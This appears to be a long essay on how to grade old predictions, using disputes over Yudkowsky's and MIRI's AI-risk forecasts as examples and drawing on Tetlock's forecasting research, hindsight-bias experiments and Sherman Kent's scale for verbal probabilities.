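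One reviewer of the post compared this kind of writing to astrology, which also consists of statements that people can later interpret as correct. The reviewer thought a prediction that people still seriously dispute after the time is up "might have been astrology the whole time". This criticism is fair for the claim about insights but too harsh for the disagreement about Cyc, where both men said plainly what they thought of a named project.

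### Reading confidence from tone

People also disagreed about how sure Yudkowsky had been when he gave no probability. A commenter on Garfinkel's post brought up Yudkowsky's writing on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that all the possible outcomes of a quantum event occur, in separate branches of the world. In 2008 Yudkowsky called this "an obvious fact" for anyone who understood certain basics, and wrote that the only remaining question was how long people would take to accept it. The commenter thought the interpretation might well be true but that Yudkowsky was too confident in it.

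Christiano didn't think Yudkowsky's claim about many-worlds belonged in a track record, since nothing had happened to settle it. But he agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident about the unseen branches and had been wrong to compare many-worlds to the fact that the Earth goes round the Sun. We observe the solar system directly, so that fact would still be true even if our physics were deeply mistaken. Someone else asked to see the quotation and argued that a person can compare two very probable claims without giving them the same probability.

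Another commenter offered the analogy of a town where people have seen photos of a tiger and tracks near its victims. A resident might say that there is obviously a tiger, and that the only question is how soon everyone else will admit it, while still allowing that the photos could be a hoax. The commenter thought someone who was 99% sure of many-worlds, or even less sure, could reasonably have written what Yudkowsky wrote.

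A physicist in the discussion thought the complaint about overconfidence was misplaced. He argued that if many-worlds is true, the people who were surest of it deserve the most credit. The first commenter replied that evidence limits how sure anyone should be, and gave a made-up example in which Yudkowsky was 99.99999% sure when the evidence justified only 99.9%. The higher figure improves the log score by only 0.001 if the claim is true, but lowers it from −6.9 to −16.1 if the claim is false. So one success can hardly show whether the extra confidence was justified, and in this case nobody knew Yudkowsky's actual figure.

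A confident tone doesn't necessarily mean bad calibration. As Ngo pointed out, some people don't adjust their conclusions towards their colleagues' views, and the writer may be one of them. Numerical predictions can be ambiguous too. Shah had heard a 99.99% chance of doom attributed to Yudkowsky, but one participant said that this figure assumed no "miracles" and guessed that Yudkowsky's overall estimate was nearer 95%. Shah had told Ngo that he was trying to predict Yudkowsky's views accurately, not to be charitable. In his experience, people who said that Yudkowsky obviously meant something more normal were usually wrong.

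### What MIRI had said about human values

A dispute over a whole line of argument began in 2023. Barnett (2023) wrote in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 generally did what users intended and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He thought Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their MIRI colleague Nate Soares should therefore conclude that making AI safe was easier than they had believed.

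Barnett gives what he calls a rough caricature of their reply, in which they had never doubted that an advanced AI would understand human values, but had doubted that anyone could make it care about those values. Soares wrote that he remembered people saying that of course an AI could learn about values by reading Wikipedia, but "the hard bit is in making it care".

Barnett agreed about understanding, but he argued that MIRI had described another difficulty, specifying human values in a form that people could read and put into a machine. In 2016 Soares had written that extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, he used the example of Mickey Mouse, whose enchanted broom floods the room because its instructions leave out most of what Mickey cares about. He called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Yudkowsky's essay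 "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" describes a genie that grants your wish to get your mother out of a building, but does so in ways you would hate.

Some of MIRI's old writing supports its reply, though. In its 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes in a footnote, MIRI warned that an AI clever enough to work out the intended goals must still be built to pursue them. Together, the quotations suggest that MIRI expected trouble both with specifying values and with making an AI care about them, but they don't show how much of the trouble it attributed to each. GPT-4 should change MIRI's mind very little if MIRI thought specification was a hundredth of the problem, but a great deal if it thought specification was half.

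A narrower claim was easier to grade because it was about the order of events. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 does before it could match humans in general science. Both sides could see that the language ability had come first.

A year later Barnett stood by his argument but regretted his careless wording, which he thought had predictably led readers to misinterpret him. The dispute continued in LessWrong's review of posts from 2023, whose results came out in February 2025. By then Yudkowsky had added a disclaimer to the genie essay denying that the story was a parable about AI, and one reviewer found the denial implausible. Another reviewer invoked the "Death of the Author", the idea from literary criticism that writers don't get to decide what their texts mean, and argued that someone who read the essays in 2024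 knows what they said better than someone who read them in 2008 and relies on memory.

### Rules for choosing a reading

If graders go by the literal wording, other people can repeat the grading from the text alone. This rewards authors who make exact claims, but it also protects those who choose words that no event could contradict. Nobody has shown that a human-level mind couldn't run on a 2008 desktop, so Yudkowsky's estimate hasn't been disproved on a literal reading, even though progress has taken vastly more computing power. Critics can also abuse the rule by quoting a sentence without the qualification next to it, so graders should at least read the whole passage. Literal reading doesn't help with a parable, which makes no literal claim about AI.

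A scorer can interpret a prediction as readers understood it at the time, which makes authors responsible for the impression they gave. Comments under an old blog post can show what readers understood, and people wrote them before the outcome was known. But this rule punishes authors for other people's mistakes. Many readers thought Barnett was accusing MIRI of having said that AI wouldn't understand human values, although he had explicitly said he wasn't. Under this rule, he would get a bad grade for a claim he never made. A partisan scorer can also choose which readers to count.

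One reason to accept authors' later explanations is that they sometimes know about context that nobody else remembers. But this is also the easiest rule to abuse, because an author who knows what happened can remember having meant it, even without intending to deceive. Christiano's correction and Yudkowsky's recollection of the car-design argument were both later explanations. Habryka could check Christiano's against the original comment, but a search of the debate didn't find the argument Yudkowsky recalled. A sensible compromise is to let authors point to passages that graders have missed, but not add anything that isn't in the text.

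Graders can also grade each plausible reading separately and report the range. The 2001 guess gets a narrow range because it is a miss on every reading, while the claim about a few insights ranges from miss to hit. This is the most honest of the rules when the text is ambiguous, but a defender can add strained readings until every miss might be a hit. To limit this, people who don't know the outcome should write the list of readings, and each reading should be based on a passage in the text.

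Anyone who says a prediction succeeded or failed should have to show that it did so on every plausible reading. If neither can be shown, the scorer counts the prediction as undecided and publishes the number of undecided cases with the hits and misses. If most of a person's predictions are undecided, readers can't learn much from the record about how far to trust that person. Averaging the grades within a range instead would be a mistake, because it would give an author half a point for every sentence that might mean anything.

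## Conditional, open-ended and untestable predictions

A prediction can be clear and still be impossible to mark right or wrong. Scorers should void a prediction if its condition was never met, leave it pending if it has no deadline, score part of it if making it may have changed the outcome, and count it as uninformative if no event could contradict it.

### Conditions that never came about

Yudkowsky's 1999 essay on nanotechnology, the oldest example in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, contains another prediction besides the failed date of 2010. Yudkowsky thought that if the technology came before an AI smarter than people, someone would almost certainly misuse it deliberately, and that it could destroy the planet. Nobody has built that kind of nanotechnology, so we can't tell whether people would have misused it. The date is a miss, but the claim about misuse is void and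 counts neither for nor against him.

Treating a prediction as void because a condition wasn't met is fair only if the author stated that condition beforehand. When Habryka defended Yudkowsky's 2001 guess about AI, he mentioned faster chip progress and more talent, but Yudkowsky hadn't made his guess depend on either. Habryka's point may show that the guess was reasonable, but it still counts as a miss.

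A forecaster could avoid being wrong by attaching an unlikely condition to every bold claim. A published record should therefore include the number of predictions that were void because their conditions were not met. If the forecaster clearly expected a condition to be met, that expectation is also a prediction and can be scored.

### Doom "without miracles"

Some probabilities depend on a condition that most readers never hear about. The 99.99% chance of doom attributed to Yudkowsky seems to be conditional on a future "without miracles". One commenter took that phrase to mean "assuming that his claims are never overly pessimistic" and guessed that his overall figure was nearer 95%.

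Both numbers could be sincere. Let m be the chance of a miracle, and suppose that a miracle would always save humanity. The overall chance of doom is then

0.9999 × (1 − m)

which comes to 95% if m is about 5%. If humanity would still die out half the time after a miracle, m would have to be about 10%.

Confusing the two numbers changes the score a lot. If humanity survives, a forecast of 99.99% gets a log score of −9.21, while one of 95% gets −3.00. In Shah's example about preventing pandemics, 95% makes the work 20 times less valuable, while 99.99% makes it 10,000 times less valuable.

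The 99.99% is also hard to score because it is conditional on Yudkowsky's claims. If humanity survives because those claims were too pessimistic, the condition failed and the number is void. If his supporters treat survival as proof that a miracle must have happened, no outcome could count against it. To score it, someone would have to list in advance the claims it assumes.

The overall probability doesn't have this problem, but Yudkowsky's wasn't on record in the discussion. One commenter thought that an anonymous survey answer of 96% to 98% sounded like him. Another didn't know who had written the answer, and pointed out that only five respondents had identified themselves as MIRI researchers.

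The commenter who explained the phrase called the habit "wildly bad epistemic practice". It is risky because people repeat the number and drop the condition, but many experts do something similar without saying so. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's 2005 book, Collins reports that experts almost always calculated their odds as if their own understanding of the world was correct, and few allowed for the chance that it was wrong unless someone asked.

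### Predictions with no deadline

Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 that civilization would keep changing until it either created superintelligence or wiped itself out, even if that took a billion years. No amount of waiting can refute this prediction, so it stays pending.

If the author gave some idea of the timing, the wait provides partial evidence. Suppose that in 2000 two people predicted when human-level AI would arrive. One gave a median of 10 years, meaning a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2010, and the other gave a median of 50 years. Suppose also that each thought the chance of arrival was the same in every year in which it hadn't yet happened. For a median of m years, the probability that it still hasn't arrived after t years is

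2^(−t/m)

| Not arrived by | Median of 10 years | Median of 50 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.7 |
| 2020 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 3.0 |
| 2026 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 4.2 |
| 2050 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 16 |

If human-level AI has not arrived by 2026, the evidence favours the second person's forecast by about 4.2 to 1. A reader who at first trusted both forecasts equally should now think the second is about 81% likely to be the better one.

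That lead could disappear within a year. The first person gave a 1.10% probability to arrival in the twenty-seventh year, and the second gave it 0.96%, so the first would come out slightly ahead if AI arrived then. Under these assumptions, arrival before about 2029 favours the person with the 10-year median. Anyone who publishes the 4.2 should therefore label it as an interim score.

The example also assumes that both people meant the same thing by human-level AI and agree that it hasn't arrived. If they used different definitions, one forecast might already have come true while the other was still pending.

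Few forecasters think the yearly chance is constant. Yudkowsky's 2001 guess was a range that ended in 2020. If he was 70% sure of that range, he gave later dates at most a 30% chance, and if he was 90% sure, at most 10%. A constant yearly chance also implies that AI is certain to arrive eventually, which some people doubt. And the calculation takes into account only whether AI has arrived, not how close researchers have come.

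### Why extinction forecasts are lopsided

People can score a prediction of human extinction only if it turns out to be wrong, because nobody would be left to score it if it came true.

The Brier score doesn't reward honest forecasts of human extinction. Suppose the real chance of extinction by some date is 30%, and one forecaster says 30% while another says 0%. If people survive to calculate the scores, the first forecaster gets 0.09 and the second gets a perfect 0. Normally a forecaster who says 0% risks a terrible score if the event happens, but here nobody would be alive to record it. The only score anyone can record for a forecast of probability p is p², so forecasters always get the best score by saying 0%, whatever they believe. The log score has the same defect.

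Survival is still evidence, though. Suppose a man is told that a revolver is fully loaded, plays Russian roulette with it, and survives. He should doubt what he was told, even though he couldn't have observed the other outcome. Similarly, if one person gave extinction by a certain date a 98% chance and another gave it 2%, survival past that date favours the second forecast by 49 to 1.

When a prediction of extinction has a distant deadline, survival so far is very weak evidence against it. Suppose that in 2022 a pessimist gave a 95% chance that AI would kill everyone by 2100, and an optimist gave 4%, which is in the range of Garfinkel's estimate for the century. If each spreads the risk evenly over the years, the pessimist gave an 86% chance of surviving until 2026 and the optimist gave 99.8%. Four years of survival favour the optimist by only about 1.16 to 1. Survival counts even less against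 a pessimist who thinks the danger will begin only when AI surpasses people.

Because extinction forecasts can lower a person's score but never raise it, scorers should report them separately instead of averaging them with the rest.

### Warnings that may have changed the outcome

Suppose a researcher warns that criminals will use a company's chatbot to write malicious software within a year. The company adds a filter, and the year passes without any such crime. The researcher may have been wrong, or her warning may have led the company to add a filter that prevented the crime.

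A scorer can grade part of this prediction by looking at similar chatbots whose makers took no precautions. If criminals used those chatbots to write malicious software, the researcher was probably right about the danger and deserves some credit. If they didn't, the filter is a weak explanation for why the misuse she predicted didn't happen. If every company took precautions, the scorer has no comparison and must leave the claim about the danger unscored. If she also predicted that the company would ignore her, that part was wrong.

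The same question may one day arise about Yudkowsky. If advanced AI turns out to be safe, his admirers can say that his warnings helped. Ngo thought Yudkowsky's main effect was to get people to start technical work on AI safety much earlier. Shah agreed that his influence was probably good, but wasn't sure that many fewer people would be doing the work without him. Shah had also heard several machine-learning researchers dismiss the subject as "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky".

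This defence doesn't help with the 1999 prediction about nanotechnology. As Garfinkel understands it, the organization that became MIRI was originally meant to build a safe superintelligence before nanotechnology could destroy the world. It didn't build one, and the dangerous nanotechnology still didn't arrive, so the warning can hardly explain its absence.

Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. An executive might predict that AI will write most of her company's software, then order her staff to use it. If the prediction comes true, she deserves credit as a manager, but her success is weaker evidence of how well she predicts things she doesn't control.

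### Claims that no event could contradict

Some people say that a machine will never truly understand language. If they accept no test of true understanding, they can dismiss anything a machine does as imitation. Their claim is then uninformative as a forecast, though it may express a serious philosophical view.

Cautious wording can have the same effect. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) gives the pattern "All else equal, if we go down path x, this outcome might happen." An AI version would be "All else equal, letting anyone download powerful models might lead to disaster." All else is never equal outside a laboratory, and "might" can mean any probability from 10% to 90%.

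The scorer should ask the author what they would expect to see if the prediction were wrong. If they name something, the prediction becomes a forecast from that day on, but they get no credit for earlier years. If they can't name anything, the scorer should count the prediction as neither a hit nor a miss.

### The excuses experts made

A testable forecast can become untestable once its author explains it away. Tetlock studied this in his book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, he collected about 28,000 forecasts from some 280 economists, political scientists, journalists and others whose work involved forecasting. The project ran for almost 20 years. For each question, the experts divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position.

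He placed the experts on a scale from "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, to "foxes", who combine many smaller ones. The foxes were more accurate. When events went against them, experts drew on a fairly small set of defences:

| Defence | When it is legitimate |
|---|---|
| It almost happened | The author predicted a quantity, and the result was close to it |
| Only the timing was off | The original forecast left a stated probability for later dates |
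| It was bad luck | The author's other forecasts at that confidence come true about as often as they should |
| All else was not equal | The author named the condition in advance |
| It was the right mistake, because it is better to be safe than sorry | The author presented it as a precaution and gave the probability separately |
| The period was too short for the long-term trend to show | The author said in advance how long the trend would take |

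Collins writes that experts commonly called their own failed predictions near misses, but almost nobody made the same excuse for other people's. The hedgehogs who appealed to long-term trends had such different ideologies that only a few of them could be right. Some forecasters who started out confident in their own ability ended up sounding like radical sceptics about forecasting in general.

Tetlock tried changing the scoring to allow for excuses such as near misses and "right mistakes", but the hedgehogs still did worse than the foxes.

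Bad luck sometimes explains a failure, since one in five forecasts made with 80% confidence should fail. But *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence* reports that experts in Tetlock's earlier research who were at least 80% certain were right only 45% of the time. Luck could explain some of that gap if many experts had answered the same question, because a single surprise, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, would make them all wrong.

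The book also measured how far experts changed their minds after a surprise, compared with the change probability theory required. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of her theory, and then an event happens that had a 20% chance under her theory and a 60% chance under the rival theory. Her confidence should fall to 57%. On average, foxes moved 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs moved 19%. In this example, that would leave a fox at about 66% and a hedgehog at about 76%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

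The excuse about timing is more reasonable for AI than for elections, because a technology that is late may still arrive. Even so, someone who said "by 2010" should be scored as wrong about the date, while any claim about what the technology will do stays pending. The "right mistake" excuse, that overstating a risk is the safer error, is harder to defend. Garfinkel argues that exaggerating the risk from AI can lead people to neglect other dangers, make them anxious and damage the reputation of those who work on the problem. A 10% chance of catastrophe would be enough to justify great precautions, so nobody needs to exaggerate it to 90% to make the case for them.

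### Testing rival theories along the way

People who disagree about a distant event may also disagree about something that will happen sooner. For example, Garfinkel describes Yudkowsky's scenario in the 2008 debate as one in which AI affects the world very little before the sudden leap. Hanson, by contrast, expected widespread gains.

Suppose Yudkowsky and Hanson had agreed in 2008 to test whether AI products would earn $100 billion a year before any AI could do the work of a good AI researcher. If Yudkowsky had given this a 20% chance and Hanson 80%, a yes would have favoured Hanson's view by 4 to 1. Three independent results of that strength would have favoured it by 64 to 1, without waiting for superhuman AI.

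A result like this might be weak evidence about the distant event. Garfinkel considers a sudden leap the central premise of the classic arguments for AI catastrophe. Habryka couldn't remember anyone writing that the arguments required one, and doubted that it mattered much whether AI took one week or four years to go far beyond people. Evidence of gradual progress weakens the case for doom if Garfinkel is right, but hardly affects it if Habryka is. The scorer therefore has to ask the forecaster, before the test, how much each result would change their estimate.

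Too many intermediate questions can also make forecasts worse. Tetlock asked some of his experts whether Canada would break up, then about detailed scenarios that combined elections, referendums and economic conditions. The probabilities for the simple question added up to 100%, as they should, but those for the scenarios added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among foxes. When the experts then adjusted their numbers to total 100%, the foxes' accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs'. A few separate yes-or-no questions are therefore safer than a detailed tree of scenarios.

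Ngo was optimistic about testing whole worldviews because more coherent views are easier to disprove using history. Shah replied that he more often saw several coherent views that all seemed compelling but contradicted each other, and that historical evidence had not clearly ruled out any of them. Shah's observation is a good reason to agree on tests in advance, since people can fit almost any coherent view to past events.

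But this requires the author's cooperation. A commenter quoted Yudkowsky as writing, "I consider naming particular years to be a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He feared that the probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions. A scorer could try to derive predictions from his theory herself, but if they failed, he could reasonably say she had misunderstood it.

Bensinger argued that the key claims about advanced AI can't all be tested on similar events today, so readers should also judge people by their reasoning and by how well their views explain the past. Declining to name dates isn't a forecasting error, but it leaves an author without a forecasting record, so readers have to judge his claims by the arguments.

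## Experiments on hindsight bias

Someone who judges an old argument or prediction usually knows what happened later. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as having been more predictable once you know that it happened. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) distinguishes three forms, in which people misremember what they predicted, believe that the outcome was inevitable, or believe that they could have foreseen it themselves. In one of its examples, a doctor testifies that a colleague should have spotted a tumour in an early X-ray, after seeing a later X-ray in which the tumour is obvious. Roese and Vohs point out that later knowledge is useful for deciding what to do next. It causes errors when people use it to judge someone who didn't have it.

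### How likely a past event seemed

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the founding experiments with students in Israel. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave them a 150-word description of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. A control group read only the description. Four other groups also read a sentence presenting one of the outcomes, different for each group, as what had really happened, so three of the four got false information.

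| Outcome of the war | Average probability, control group | Average probability, group that read it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. Across all versions, he made 24 comparisons like the four in the table. The reported outcome got a higher probability in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

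The students also rated on a seven-point scale how much each fact in the description mattered. One fact was that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one version of the experiment, students who had read that the British won gave this fact an average rating of 5.8, compared with 4.3 in the control group and 4.1 among students who had read that the Gurkhas won.

An outcome can teach people something about its causes, so a higher probability isn't necessarily a mistake. Fischhoff accepted that nobody can say what the right probability for a unique war was. So he asked another 80 students, who had also read an outcome, to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. Their probabilities for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points above the control group's, which was not significantly less than the original 10.8.

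In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who hadn't known what happened. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who hadn't. Their task was similar to that of a scorer trying to work out what informed people expected of AI in 2008.

### Misremembered forecasts

Before US President Richard Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, had students estimate the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the trips, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates and to say which events they believed had happened.

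Two weeks after making their forecasts, 67% of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. After three to six months, 84% did. The effect was much weaker for events they believed had not happened. Only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, not much more than the 50% expected by chance.

These errors hid how often the students had been surprised. They believed that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had happened, but hardly any of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth describe someone who gave an event a 30% chance and later remembers saying 50%. He may decide to prepare better for 50% events, and will then be surprised again by the next 30% event.

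A scorer should therefore trust what an author wrote over what the author remembers. The study also suggests an innocent explanation for why Yudkowsky remembered making an argument about car design that a later search of his debate with Hanson didn't find.

### How large the effect is

Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If people's answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of the people who don't. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations. They called this small and estimated that the bias would change the decisions of between 0% and 27% of people, depending on the task.

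Both analyses found especially large effects for almanac questions, which ask for facts such as the distance between two cities. Predictions about AI are more like the real-world events used in other studies, so the overall average effect may be too high for them.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen et al., 2021) found an effect of 0.60 among 890 people. *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (Seda et al., 2025) found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and an effect of only 0.12 with all comparisons pooled. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists another failed replication, Pinto (2024). Pinto's study also looked at symptoms of depression, and its summary is worded almost the same as Seda's, so the two may describe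 the same data. Because the results vary this much, a scorer can't correct for hindsight by subtracting a fixed number of points.

### Judging a decision by its result

A related error affects judgements about whether someone reasoned well. In the five studies in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked students to rate decisions about medical treatment or gambles. In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that stops him from working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate, and the man survives in one version of the case and dies in the other.

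The students understood that they had all the relevant information the doctor had. In the first study, almost half of them still rated the decision more highly when the treatment succeeded. Hindsight bias about the odds can't easily explain this, because both versions stated the 8% figure.

That study had only 20 participants, and each of them judged both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 people, this time comparing separate groups, and again found that the outcome affected the ratings (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

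### How the bias enters a track record

Hindsight bias can start when a scorer chooses which statements to score. The students in Fischhoff's experiment thought a fact was more important when it fitted the outcome they had read. Someone reading a 2008 essay today will probably notice the sentences about computing power, which turned out to matter a great deal, and skip the ones about a method that researchers abandoned.

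Hindsight bias can also affect how a scorer reads vague predictions. If an author wrote in 2005 that machines would soon "understand text", a reader today is likely to think of a chatbot, though the author may have meant a better search engine.

In some studies, raters judge how difficult each prediction was, so hindsight bias can directly change the score. Suppose informed people gave an event a 20% chance and a forecaster gave it 60%. If the event happens, her Brier score is 0.16 and theirs is 0.64, so she beats them by 0.48. Now suppose a rater who knows the outcome thinks informed people would have said 31%, which is about the shift Fischhoff found. Their score becomes 0.48, and the forecaster's lead shrinks by a third, to 0.32.

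If the event doesn't happen, she trails informed people by 0.32. A rater who thinks informed people would have said 9% calculates a gap of 0.35 instead. In this example, the bias reduces her credit for a hit more than it increases her blame for a miss. The Nixon study suggests that the difference may be larger in practice, since outcomes that didn't happen affected people's memories less.

Outcome bias affects how a rater judges whether the forecaster's confidence was justified. If the forecast was wrong, outcome bias and hindsight bias both make the rater harsher, because the reasoning looks poor and the predicted event looks easy to rule out. If the forecast was right, hindsight bias makes the prediction look easier than it was, but outcome bias makes the reasoning look better. We therefore can't assume that raters who know the outcome are always too harsh.

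According to Roese and Vohs, surprise can increase hindsight bias if people find an explanation that makes sense of the event. The success of large neural networks surprised many people, but they can now explain it by pointing to more data and computing power. Predictions about neural networks therefore probably look easier today than they were.

### Inventing an argument and seeing its gaps

In the comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Richard Ngo used hindsight bias to defend Yudkowsky. He argued that in hindsight, people find it hard to see how much worse than Yudkowsky they would have done at coming up with the case for AI risk themselves, and how many "dumb things" they would have said along the way.

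Fischhoff's second experiment supports part of this, because the students overestimated what they would have known. He also compared reasoning backwards from an outcome to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance might have got lost. People who first read the arguments for AI risk in their finished form may have the same problem.

But Fischhoff's students chose among four outcomes he had listed, so they didn't have to think of anything new. It may be even harder to imagine not having an idea than not knowing an outcome, but the experiments didn't test that. The experiments also can't show that Yudkowsky was exceptional. A reader might overrate her own chances of inventing the arguments and still be right that many other people could have invented them. To support his claim, Ngo would need evidence from the period, such as how many people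 thought about advanced AI without seeing the danger, and whether anyone else reached the same arguments independently.

Ngo's point about "dumb things" applies to Yudkowsky's belief that a small team could build a superhuman AI in a basement. Garfinkel thinks this belief was heavily influenced by the AI of the time, which was closer to ordinary programming than to today's machine learning. If so, the belief looks more foolish now than it did in 2008. But Hanson argued in the same debate that computing power and data were important, so at least one person saw the problem without hindsight.

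Garfinkel's own claim that the arguments of the early 2010s had "pretty crucial gaps" needs the same check. He wrote in 2022, when many researchers had stopped believing in a sudden leap in AI, and he counts their change of mind as additional evidence against Yudkowsky's confidence. But we can't tell from researchers' beliefs in 2022 what a careful person could have seen ten years earlier.

Unlike the outcome of a war, a gap in an argument can be found from the start, because a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises didn't follow when the author wrote it. Hindsight affects only our sense of how easy the gap was to notice, which we can test by looking for objections from the time. In 2008 Hanson disputed the sudden leap, so Garfinkel's claim holds up for that part of the argument. The claim is weaker for the coherence arguments, which Yudkowsky used in 2016 as the foundation of an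 introduction to AI risk. Garfinkel says "later analysis" showed their limits, but he would need an earlier objection to show that people could easily have seen the flaw.

Garfinkel also cites Yudkowsky's recollection of putting the chance of doom "around the 50% range" in the early 2010s. Fischhoff and Beyth found remembered probabilities of this kind unreliable, though their study applies only by analogy because nothing has happened yet to settle the question. But if Yudkowsky's present near-certainty has raised the figure he remembers, his real estimate was below 50%, and Garfinkel's charge of overconfidence is weaker.

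### Which remedies work

Warning raters about hindsight bias barely reduces it. Fischhoff's students still showed most of the bias when he told them to ignore the outcome. In his review of the later research, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), he concludes that warnings have "no discernible effect".

Considering how things could have gone differently may reduce hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs conclude that people show less bias when encouraged to think of other causal explanations for what happened. Guilbault and colleagues did not find smaller effects in studies that tried to reduce the bias, but they pooled different remedies, so averaging could have obscured one that works. The alternatives also need to be fairly easy to imagine, because a rater who struggles to think of any may conclude that the outcome was bound to happen.

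*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* suggests that helping people reconstruct past perspectives might reduce the bias. For a prediction about AI, a scorer could give raters articles from the year it was made and ask them to write down one or two other ways the field might have developed. This is a reasonable precaution, but the evidence for it isn't strong enough to rely on it alone.

Rating a prediction before learning the outcome is the most reliable remedy, because the rater doesn't have the knowledge that causes the bias. Fischhoff's control groups made their judgments this way. He also reports five experiments in which people gave about the same probabilities whether the event lay in the past or the future. So raters can judge an old prediction much as they would judge a new one, as long as they don't know what happened.

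Outcomes are hard to hide from raters when the predictions about AI are famous. Fischhoff chose events that his students wouldn't recognize, but nobody can hide the existence of chatbots from a rater today. Knowing about related events can also cause the bias. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues, people misremembered their estimates even when they had learned the true values only for other items in the same domain. So a rater who doesn't know how a prediction turned out may still show some bias if she knows the general history of AI. Hiding outcomes should work best for obscure predictions, or with raters who know little about the field.

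Writing a forecast down doesn't stop its author from feeling later that the outcome was obvious. In the Nixon study, students who had made written forecasts showed about as much bias as students who had made none and only imagined afterwards what they would have said. Mark Rubin's essay on preregistration describes a survey of 351 conference poster presenters. Those who had preregistered their studies, by recording their research questions and analysis plans before seeing the results, found their results no more or less expected afterwards than the others did. A written forecast still helps a scorer, because she can check the original probability without relying on anyone's memory.

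## Turning verbal forecasts into probabilities

Scoring a verbal forecast with the Brier or log score requires turning it into a probability. Researchers who study intelligence agencies do this by averaging several readers' numerical interpretations of each forecast.

### Sherman Kent's scale

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies told senior officials that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA board responsible for the text, privately put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. A few days later he learned that the State Department's planners had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. He then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

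Kent tells this story in his essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, where he proposes a scale for analysts to follow:

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take about | Accepted synonyms include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points | virtually certain, highly likely |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points | likely, we believe |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points | |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points | unlikely, we doubt |
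| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points | |

He reserved "possible" for events whose odds an analyst couldn't estimate, and he wanted nobody to put an adjective in front of it.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he calls "poets", accused him of giving language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that a careful writer can't convey an exact meaning to a careless reader, which he admitted. He gave up hope of a vocabulary that everyone would accept. Even specialists who liked fixed definitions chose different ones, and interpreters of aerial photographs used "possible" for roughly what Kent called "probable". A scorer can therefore use Kent's scale to decode a forecast only if the forecaster was following it.

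### How much readers differ

A CIA survey that Wark describes in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on what "probable" and a few equivalents mean, but much disagreement about other expressions. People can disagree even about "likely", which Kent treated as a synonym for "probable". Lehner and colleagues cite a 1983 experiment by Beyth-Marom in which interpretations of the word ranged from 30% to 80%.

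Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked them how probable Sonia thought rain was, in steps of five percentage points. Two people reading the same expression chose the same number only about 18% of the time. On average, a person's reading of an expression was about 9 points from the group's.

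Averages over many people are more useful. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools earlier studies and gets 85% for "very likely", 72% for "quite likely", 20% for "unlikely" and 12% for "very unlikely". The figure for "unlikely" is well below the 30% on Kent's scale. Kent himself warned that an analyst who sees a 30% chance and writes "unlikely" will probably sound more negative than she intends.

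The average of readers' interpretations measures what readers understood, which may differ from what the author meant. Averaging the State Department planners' readings of "serious possibility" would not have produced the 65% that Kent meant.

### Inferred probabilities in 14 documents

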